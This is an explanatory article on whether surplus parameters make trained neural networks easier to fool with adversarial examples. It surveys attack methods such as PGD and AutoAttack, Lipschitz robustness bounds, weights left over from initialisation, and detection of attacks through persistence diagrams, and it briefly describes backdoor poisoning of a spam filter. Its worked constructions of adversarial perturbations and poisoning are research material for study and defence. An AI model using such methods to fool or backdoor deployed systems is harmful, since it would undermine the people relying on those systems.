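# Over-parametrisation and adversarial vulnerability: whether surplus parameters make trained networks easier to attack

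## The claim and the terms it depends on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks are over-parametrised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit those examples exactly.

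An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in 2013. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as largely unsolved. Surplus parameters are one suspected cause, but *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the published findings contradict one another.

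In an appendix to *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022), Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob suggest that vulnerability "may increase" when networks are over-parametrised because, after training, "parameters in excess still have non-zero values, and thus are used for prediction". In support they cite Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) and *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), but they call the link "still not completely understood". *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) repeats that over-parametrised, overfitted networks are often vulnerable, and adds that there is little theoretical understanding of robustness.

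The argument is that an over-parametrised network has weights its task does not need. Training leaves them at nonzero values, so they contribute to every prediction, and an attacker can look for inputs that make that contribution large. The steps leading up to the attack are close to arithmetic. People disagree about whether the attacker gains anything, because surplus weights may add almost nothing to the output, cancel one another out, or even make the output more stable.

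### Classifiers and surplus parameters

A classifier takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input is a list of 784 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to each result (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score per class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

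Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nothing in plain gradient descent drives an unneeded weight to zero. If the loss does not depend on a weight, the weight stays where it started. (Weight decay, a common addition, shrinks all weights a little at each step, so how much remains depends on the training recipe.)

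Two definitions of over-parametrisation are in use, and they can classify the same network differently. Goibert and colleagues call a network over-parametrised when it has more parameters than there are training examples. Gupta and colleagues require more capacity than the network needs to fit the training data perfectly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which has ten classes. With H neurons in the hidden layer, such a network has 795H + 10 parameters. The networks reached an exact fit at around 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class, which takes about 50 neurons. A network with ten neurons has 7,960 parameters, almost twice the number of examples but only a fifth of what an exact fit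 requires. It is therefore over-parametrised under the first definition but not the second.

The stricter definition suits the claim better, because parameters are "excess" only relative to the number needed. It also means the claim covers fewer networks. By the same rule of thumb, Belkin and colleagues estimate that ImageNet, with roughly a million images and a thousand classes, may require a billion parameters for an exact fit, which is more than many networks built for it have. Even a huge model may have few surplus parameters if it is trained on a still larger body of data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, remarks that large language models are in many cases not over-parametrised at all.

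Surplus parameters are those a network could lose without becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs. Pruning, which removes weights after training, often leaves accuracy intact, and Goibert and colleagues take this as evidence that only a small set of parameters is essential.

### Interpolation and double descent

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, which statistics textbooks advise against. In the textbook account, as a model grows, its error on new data first falls because the model captures more of the pattern, then rises because it starts to fit chance features of the sample.

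Belkin and colleagues found that the curve often peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the data, and that test error then falls again as the model grows. They named this pattern double descent. At the threshold, there is effectively only one way to fit all the data, and that fit may swing sharply between data points. Well past the threshold, many exact fits exist, and the usual training methods tend to pick a smooth one. In one example, they fit a curve to ten data points using simple random building blocks. The size of the fitted coefficients, adjusted for the number of blocks, falls from about 695 with 40 blocks to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve is visibly smoother.

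Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, saw the same shape in modern image networks and in translation models. It was clearest when they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, but it also appeared without such noise. They also saw it over training time, where a large enough network can get better, then worse, then better again. Wilson traces the phenomenon to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with linear models. A complete theory for deep networks is still missing, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

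The ten-point example is a problem for the claim about attacks. The larger fit uses many small coefficients, few of them zero and most of them unnecessary for passing through ten points, yet it is smoother than the smaller fit. So non-zero surplus weights alone do not make a function sensitive. Similarly, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured how complex trained networks are on unseen inputs and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. But double descent is about average error on ordinary inputs, and a model with low average error can still fail badly on the worst nearby input, which is what an attacker looks for.

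### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed size of that change, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels of a standard image.

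A made-up linear classifier shows how small changes to an image can change a model's answer. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, none of them close to either limit. Each pixel has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The score is the weighted sum, and a positive score means "cat". One image scores 0.2. The attacker shifts every pixel by 8/255, about 0.031, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.00031, but together they lower it by 0.31, to −0.11, so the image is no longer classified as a cat. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.01, roughly a thirtieth as much. The model is vulnerable even though it has no surplus weights in any obvious sense.

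In a deep network the best direction changes from place to place, so the attacker has to feel the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its ℓ∞ version as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct class and ℓ for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker keeps only its sign, moves every pixel by a step α, and then applies the projection Π, which brings any pixel changed by more than the budget back to the limit. Rice and colleagues, for example, mostly use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step the size of the whole budget.

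A model's natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and its robust error is the remainder.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

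For each batch of training examples, PGD searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most (the inner maximum). Gradient descent then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs (the outer minimum). A low enough worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on those inputs. But PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the true worst case may be worse than the one the network trained on.

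Wu and colleagues train the network to minimise the ordinary loss on x plus λ times the extra loss that the attack causes. With λ = 1, this is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. A larger λ gives more weight to keeping predictions steady under attack and relatively less to getting unmodified inputs right.

### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

When PGD fails to fool a network, the network may be robust, or PGD may have got stuck. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common reasons for getting stuck. One is a badly chosen fixed step size. The other is that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. In one published defence that Croce and Hein attacked, the gradient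 was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more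 than 10%.

That record matters when comparing small and large networks because, if size affects how well an attack runs, a difference in measured robustness may come from the attack rather than the networks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that failed attacks may explain some of the contradictions in the literature. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could succeed where it failed.

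### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A lower limit requires a proof, and the simplest proofs use the Lipschitz constant. This is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function with constant L satisfies

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

In the cat example, changing each pixel by at most r can shift the score by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × r, so L is 10. The image scored 0.2 and the prediction flips at zero, so at least one pixel must change by 0.2/10 = 0.02 or more to flip it. That is slightly more than 5/255, so this image is safe under a budget of 5/255 but not under 8/255.

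With several classes, the relevant distance is the margin M, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose the input moves by a straight-line distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most L·r. The gap between two entries closes fastest when the top one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the distance moved. So the prediction cannot change as long as

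r < M / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this relation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the factor √2 changes with the norm. With the factor √2, a network with a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 is safe against perturbations of size up to about 0.21.

L alone does not determine the safe radius, because doubling every score doubles both M and L and leaves the radius unchanged. The exact constant is also hard to compute for a deep network. Each layer has its own constant, which for a table of weights is the most by which it can stretch any input. The easy estimate of L multiplies these constants, and the product is usually far too large. Although a small L with a large margin proves safety, a large estimate of L does not show that a network is vulnerable. Researchers therefore often look at the local Lipschitz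 constant, which covers only inputs within the budget around a given example.

The guarantee is also only that the prediction stays the same across the neighbourhood, so a network that is wrong about an image may be wrong throughout that neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose prediction no allowed change can alter. A network that gives every input the same answer has perfect stability but is useless as a classifier. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

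### Attacks on the training data

The attacks described so far happen at test time, when the weights are fixed and the attacker controls only the input. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds altered examples to the training set and so influences the weights. A backdoor is a behaviour the attacker plants this way, and the trigger is the mark on an input that sets it off.

Manoj and Blum give the example of a spam filter. The attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an inconspicuous character to each message, labels the messages "not spam" and gets them into the training data. The trained filter works normally on ordinary mail, so its owner notices nothing, but it lets through any spam that carries the character. The trigger, here the added character, can be large as long as it leaves the true class of the message unchanged.

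Both kinds of attack belong to a model's attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can make it misbehave. The surface is even larger for language models, because attackers can write any prompt they like and no budget applies. Surplus parameters could enlarge one part of the surface without affecting another. Goibert and colleagues' explanation is about test-time attacks, but one of the three studies they cite for it, by Manoj and Blum, is about poisoning.

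### What "more parameters" can mean

The simplest way to add parameters is to make a network wider, with more neurons in each layer, or deeper, with more layers. Neither change affects the images, the pixels the attacker can alter, or the attacker's perturbation budget.

Longer training adds no parameters, but it is part of the debate because it makes a network more complex by one measure, effective model complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues define this as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error, and more training time raises that number.

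Adding input dimensions is a separate kind of change. A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate, so it gains weights only when the input gets longer, which normally gives the attacker more to change. If the cat image had 4,000 pixels with weights of the same size, the same budget would move the score by 1.25 instead of 0.31. Some of the apparent effect of parameters in linear models may therefore be an effect of dimension. Some experiments separate the two. One, in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), raises the number of features the model receives from 1,000 to 16,000 but confines the attacker to a fixed space of 1,000 dimensions.

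The last term, the class of functions, means everything a model could compute under some setting of its parameters. A richer class usually comes with more parameters, but the parameter count is a poor guide to richness because limiting the size of the weights can shrink the class without removing any parameters. Theorems about function classes concern what a model could fit, whereas training selects one function from the class. Wilson argues that training a very flexible model with a built-in bias towards simple solutions will often select a simple function.

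The three studies behind the claim varied different things. Rice and colleagues varied the length of adversarial training and, in separate experiments, the width of the network. Wu and colleagues varied the width of a 34-layer image network, together with λ. For their theorems, Manoj and Blum varied how rich the class of functions is relative to the data, rather than training larger networks. In their linear case, this means an input space with more dimensions than the data occupy.

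## Weights left over from initialisation

Goibert and colleagues' explanation depends on weights that stay nonzero although the task does not need them. This happens most simply when the input that a weight multiplies is zero in every training example. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is its input times a factor common to all the weights, so a zero input gives a zero gradient, and plain gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value.

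The same goes for every neuron in the first layer of a larger network, and for directions that combine several coordinates. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training data. Every training step then changes their two weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights keeps its starting value. That difference has no effect on the network's output for the training data.

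These leftover weights have no effect on ordinary inputs, because each one multiplies a zero. But an attacker can choose an input that makes those values nonzero.

### A worked example

Suppose every input has 10,001 coordinates. The first is either 1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other 10,000 are always zero. A linear classifier starts with random weights of standard deviation 0.1. Training raises the first weight to 5 and leaves the other 10,000 unchanged. The classifier gets every ordinary input right, with a score of 5 or −5.

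The minimum ℓ₂ distance needed to bring a linear score to zero is the score divided by the ℓ₂ norm of the weights. Without the unused coordinates, this distance would be 5/5 = 1, and the attacker would have to reduce the first coordinate to zero. With them, the norm is √(5² + 10,000 × 0.1²) = √125 ≈ 11.2, and the distance falls to about 0.45.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can shift every coordinate at once, so the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. A normally distributed weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has an average absolute value of about 0.08, and 10,000 of them add up to about 798. The distance falls from 1 to 5/803, or about 0.006.

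As with the cat image, random noise of the same size would barely move the score.

The effect depends on how large the leftover weights are compared with the trained one:

| Trained weight | Standard deviation of the 10,000 leftover weights | Smallest ℓ₂ change | Smallest ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
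| 5 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

A smaller initialisation therefore removes the effect, though it has to be much smaller to protect against ℓ∞ attacks than against ℓ₂ attacks. A linear classifier can even start from zero, but networks with hidden layers can't, because they usually learn badly when their starting weights are identical.

Weight decay has the same result during training. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Fitting the data keeps restoring the first weight, while the others only shrink. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the leftover weights shrink to 0.7% of their starting size after 5,000 steps. If the first weight stays at 5, the smallest ℓ₂ change is back to 1.00 by then, but the smallest ℓ∞ change is only about 0.48 and takes 10,000 steps to reach 0.99.

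Both parts of this account hold in real language models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding gets a gradient of exactly zero. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data are public. They found 251 input embeddings with lengths near zero, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. All but one of these embeddings had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², about what the product of all the weight-decay steps predicts. Every token that occurred in the sample had an embedding of length 0.11 to 0.60. Without weight decay, the embeddings of unseen tokens stay near their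 starting size. They also do so in models that use one table for both input and output, because the output side sends every token a gradient at every step.

Liu and colleagues studied failures of further training and did not test attacks. Their survey does show that whether leftover weights survive depends on the training recipe. Near-zero embeddings of usable tokens appeared in 67 of 190 models with separate input and output tables, and in none of the 101 that use one table for both.

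### Attacks that leave the data

The data manifold is the region of input space that ordinary data occupy. For photographs this region is thin, because almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. An on-manifold attack moves an input to another point within the region, and an off-manifold attack moves it outside. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) illustrates both with a handwritten 5 altered so that a network classifies it as a 3. The on-manifold attack redraws the digit in a way that could also mislead a person. The off-manifold attack makes faint changes to the background, and a person still sees a 5.

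In the worked example, the only on-manifold route is along the first coordinate, and its length is 1 whatever the leftover weights are. Leftover weights open up off-manifold attacks only. (An attacker who can alter the training data has another use for unused directions, which is to write a backdoor into them.)

Attacks on trained networks do seem to move inputs mostly off the data manifold. The thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) breaks adversarial changes into principal components, directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them, and reports that the top components contribute very little. This fits the leftover-weight account, but it would also fit any account in which networks behave erratically where they have seen little data.

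### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of the mechanism for networks with one hidden layer. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The input has d coordinates, and all the data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so they do not vary in the other ℓ directions. Each coordinate of wᵢ starts as a random normal number with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights uᵢ are set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed. Ordinary or stochastic gradient descent trains the wᵢ on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The theorem holds for any number of training examples, however they are arranged within the subspace.

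Take any input x₀ in the subspace, whether or not it was in the training set, and let k be the number of hidden neurons active on it. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient of N at x₀ in the unused directions has length at least

√( kℓ / 2md )

The reason is the same as in the linear example. In the unused directions, the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' starting weights, each multiplied by ±1/√m. This sum has variance k/(md) along each unused direction. Over ℓ such directions, its squared length is about kℓ/(md), and the theorem's lower bound is half that. If half the neurons are active and three quarters of the directions are unused, the gradient has length at least 0.43, regardless of how long the network is trained or how good the data is.

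A steep gradient does not prove that an attack exists, because the output could level off before it changes sign. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that some change z, lying entirely in the unused directions, flips the prediction and has length at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

Here k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the current prediction. To build z for an input with a positive score, the attacker adds up the unused parts of the weights of all neurons with negative output weights, subtracts those of all neurons with positive output weights, and scales the result. Moving along z then raises the input to the neurons with negative output weights without raising the input to the others. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so changing the input to one neuron barely affects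 the rest. The attacker can use the same direction for every input, changing only its sign and length.

Whether z is small depends on the size of the score. Once the logistic loss is low, its gradient shrinks exponentially, and Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops when the smallest margin reaches about log²(d). An input whose coordinates are around 1 in size has length about √d. For large enough d, the score, and therefore z, is much smaller than this length, at least for the training points closest to the boundary.

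The theorem that an attack exists also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), where ℓ is the number of unused directions, m the number of hidden neurons and d the number of input coordinates. With 784 coordinates, as in MNIST, this permits at most three hidden neurons even if nearly every direction is unused. With 150,528 coordinates, as in a 224 by 224 colour image, it permits about 200. Melamed and colleagues describe the restriction as a limitation of their proof technique, and their theorem about the gradient does not need it. But the proof that an attack exists covers only narrow networks, which weakens it as evidence against large ones.

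### Remedies and experiments

Their remedies are the ones from the linear example. If the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the gradient in the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Choosing β = 1/(d√2) brings it below 1/√d. Dividing the score by the gradient then gives a rough estimate that an attack must be about as long as the input. With weight decay (an ℓ₂ penalty), the bound under standard initialisation shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per training step, just as the OLMoE embeddings did. Both results bound the gradient at a point, so they are evidence of robustness but don't guarantee it. Neither remedy affects on-manifold attacks.

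Experiments on small problems support this. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets: random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, then used PGD to find how far 200 random points had to move before the predicted label changed. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted and off-manifold attacks needed larger changes, but attacks confined to the data subspace were almost unaffected.

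The projection makes the assumption exactly true. Without it, 153 of MNIST's 784 principal components carry 95% of the variance, and for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) the figure is 216 of 3,072. The remaining directions still carry a little variance, so the weights along them receive a gradient and move, given time. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) points out that nobody can calculate the number of unused directions exactly for real data, since a curved manifold spreads over more dimensions than it locally has. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

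The task may also need some faint directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers data whose classes overlap along the main directions and separate only along a faint one. The best classifier depends on the faint direction, but gradient descent learns it very slowly, so training ends with a boundary much closer to the data than it could have been. An attacker can again exploit an undertrained weight, but this weight isn't surplus, and shrinking it would make the network easier to attack.

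### Width or unused input directions

The bound in the gradient theorem depends on k/m, the share of hidden neurons that are active, and on ℓ/d, the share of input directions that are unused. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of leftover weights. But if the same share of neurons is active, the bound does not change, because each output weight starts out smaller by a factor of √2. So within this theorem, widening a network can add any number of leftover weights without making it more sensitive.

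Unused input directions do make a difference, and how much depends on the norm. The worked example kept the standard deviation at 0.1 for simplicity. Standard initialisation would use 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, and the table shows that the smallest ℓ₂ change is then 0.98, almost unaffected. In general, the leftover weights of one neuron have a total ℓ₂ length of about √(ℓ/d), which can never exceed 1 by much. The sum of their sizes is about 0.8 · ℓ/√d, which grows without limit as unused coordinates pile up. Under standard initialisation, then, the ℓ₂ effect depends on the share of unused directions, and the ℓ∞ effect on their number as well. (Melamed and colleagues can still call their ℓ₂ perturbation small because they compare it with an input of length √d, whereas the input in the worked example has length 1.)

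Width could matter in deeper layers. On ordinary data, the activations of a wide hidden layer may have no component along many directions, and the next layer's weights along those directions would get no gradient either. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies to a network with two layers, only one of which is trained. The argument also holds less exactly in deeper layers, because their inputs change as the earlier layers train.

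### What changes with longer training

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights stop mattering once training has converged. With the logistic loss and no weight decay, the weights that the data use grow without limit while the leftover ones do not change, so the leftover weights' share of the total shrinks towards zero. The last row of the table shows the start of this process, with the trained weight at 50 and the smallest ℓ₂ change back to 0.98. On this view, the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe comes from stopping training early and starting with large weights.

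The objection is correct about the limit, but training can take a very long time to approach it. In the worked example, the trained weight eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. At a fixed learning rate, growing from 5 to 50 would take more than 10¹⁹ times as many steps as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect remains a factor in practice because training is always finite.

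They attribute off-manifold attacks mainly to weights learned during training, rather than to weights left over from initialisation. In their model, each cluster of examples has its own random offset in the extra dimensions, much as photographs from one source might share a slight tint. Because the offsets differ between clusters, gradient descent puts weight on them, and these weights remain after convergence. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the smallest off-manifold ℓ∞ attack shrinks towards zero, while the smallest ℓ₂ attack levels off. In simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. If that holds more widely, removing leftover weights would leave much of the off-manifold vulnerability in place.

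Tests on real images support an effect of input dimension. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The networks were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at higher resolutions, although they had the same number of weights at each size and the estimated number of dimensions the images really occupy hardly changed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 192 networks trained on three image collections at four resolutions. As resolution rose, a smaller mean squared change per pixel was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

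One model tested by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels internally, so the model's size does not change with the input resolution. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the change needed to fool it, measured per pixel, fell tenfold (from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷) as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ₂ length of the change roughly doubled. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, in the data or in the architecture.

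Leftover weights are a doubtful explanation for these results. Most of the networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Even if a patch of background never varies, the rest of the image trains those weights.

There is more direct evidence that starting weights affect robustness, but it does not isolate the effect of the unused ones. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on MNIST using several standard random initialisation methods. The networks were about equally accurate on unmodified digits, but under attack at ε = 0.1, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst initialisations was around 60%. In networks that classify documents by their citation links, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution raised the attacks' success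 rate. The gaps were 5% to 15% when the attacker could alter 30% or 40% of the links.

Ennadir and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move the output. The bound grows with the size of the starting weights, and each layer contributes a factor that roughly doubles with every pass through the training data, reaching about 10¹⁵ after 50 passes. They note a tighter version for small learning rates. But a large bound, like a large estimate of the Lipschitz constant, does not show that a network is vulnerable. Their experiments change the scale of all the starting weights, including those that training later changes, so part of the gap may come from the networks having learned different functions.

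### Traces of attacks in under-optimised edges

Goibert and colleagues looked inside trained networks while the networks processed adversarial images. They hypothesise that ordinary inputs travel through a few well-trained connections, which they call highway edges, while adversarial inputs spread through connections that training hardly developed.

To test it, they turn each input into a graph in which the neurons are points and the connections between them are edges. The strength of an edge is the size of the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The network's weights stay the same, but this induced graph is different for every input because the activations differ.

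They then keep only the under-optimised edges, which are those with the lowest magnitude increase, |final weight| − |starting weight|. The fraction kept was 2.5% for the network trained on MNIST, 5% for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 27.5% for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 30% for CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 they used only the last convolutional and linear layers.

A persistence diagram summarises the shape of what remains. The procedure starts with no edges and adds them one at a time, strongest first. Small connected pieces appear and grow, and when two join, the one that appeared later ends. The diagram records each piece as a point giving the edge strengths at which it appeared and ended. A graph of scattered, unrelated flows therefore gives more points than a graph dominated by one connected flow. With a small network on MNIST and PGD at ε = 0.1, counting the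 points was enough to show a difference between clean and attacked digits.

For harder cases they trained a one-class support vector machine on the diagrams of clean images only, as a detector that scores how normal a new diagram looks. They tested it on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and on residual networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10, against three attacks: PGD; Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest ℓ₂ change that causes a misclassification; and Boundary, which uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. They compared it with two other detectors. LID measures how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced inside the network, and the other uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an input's activations lie from those typical of each class.

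The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random clean input as more normal than a random attacked one. Guessing gives 0.5. On SVHN against PGD at ε = 0.01, persistence diagrams reached 0.873, LID 0.776 and Mahalanobis 0.712. The 80% confidence interval for the diagrams, 0.851 to 0.902, lies above those of the other two methods. When the detectors could also train on attacked examples, the AUCs rose to 0.884, 0.835 and 0.772. The diagrams did best on all the datasets except CIFAR-10, where the methods did about equally well. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the diagrams again did better against PGD, but neither they nor LID detected the other two attacks well. The starting weights of that network were not available, so Goibert and colleagues selected edges by small final weight instead.

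On the CIFAR-10 network, diagrams built from under-optimised edges detected attacks better than those built from well-optimised edges. The diagrams also detected PGD attacks almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on standard ones, whereas LID and Mahalanobis got worse. Goibert and colleagues conclude that all types of adversarial example exploit under-optimised edges, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a comparison with one attack.

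Detection shows that the under-optimised edges carry traces of an attack, but not that they cause the misclassification. The weights are identical for clean and attacked inputs, so the detector can only be picking up changes in activations. A successful attack has to change activations somewhere, and when a neuron's activation changes, so does the strength of every edge leaving it, including edges with no part in the error. Attacks may just be easier to detect in under-optimised edges, because well-optimised edges also vary a lot between ordinary images. A better test would be an attack designed to leave the under-optimised edges undisturbed. If it succeeded as easily as before, those edges could not be the cause. None of the three attacks attempts this. Another test is to remove the edges and attack the network again. Goibert and colleagues tried this on one MNIST network, encouraged by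 a formula that expresses a network's sensitivity as a sum over paths.

The selection criterion also has a problem, because it ranks a weight that shrank during training, whose magnitude increase is negative, below one that never moved, whose increase is zero. If more than 2.5% of the MNIST network's weights shrank, as seems likely, the edges selected there are those that shrank most. Training changed those weights a good deal, so they are not leftovers in the sense of the worked example, and gradient descent may have actively suppressed them.

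Goibert and colleagues also did not compare networks with many and few surplus parameters on the same task. They used a different architecture for each dataset. Their detection results are therefore compatible with over-parametrisation being harmful, harmless or helpful.

### Whether trained networks leave parameters unused

The argument assumes that a network much larger than its task requires will have many idle weights. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, which asks whether a network will use however many weights it has.

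They trained the same kind of network at several widths, without weight decay. Then they removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, measured accuracy, and repeated this without any retraining until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The share of weights left at that point is their measure of how much of the network is in use. If the task needed a fixed number of weights, that share would collapse as networks got wider. For fully connected networks on MNIST it fell much more slowly:

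| Width, relative to the default | Weights | Share still needed | Share expected if the number needed were fixed | Weights removed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | 62,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 151,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | 361,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | 1,309,000 |

The widest network needed around 620,000 weights for a task that a network with 24,000 weights in total can also do, though less accurately. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, the share stayed between 53% and 55% at all four widths tested. So wider networks spread the task over more weights, rather than working like a small network surrounded by idle parameters. But the number of removable weights still grows with width, and in the fully connected networks their share grows too. Networks that are not over-parametrised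 can also have surplus weights. The narrowest network had fewer than half as many parameters as training examples, and could still lose about 30% of its parameters.

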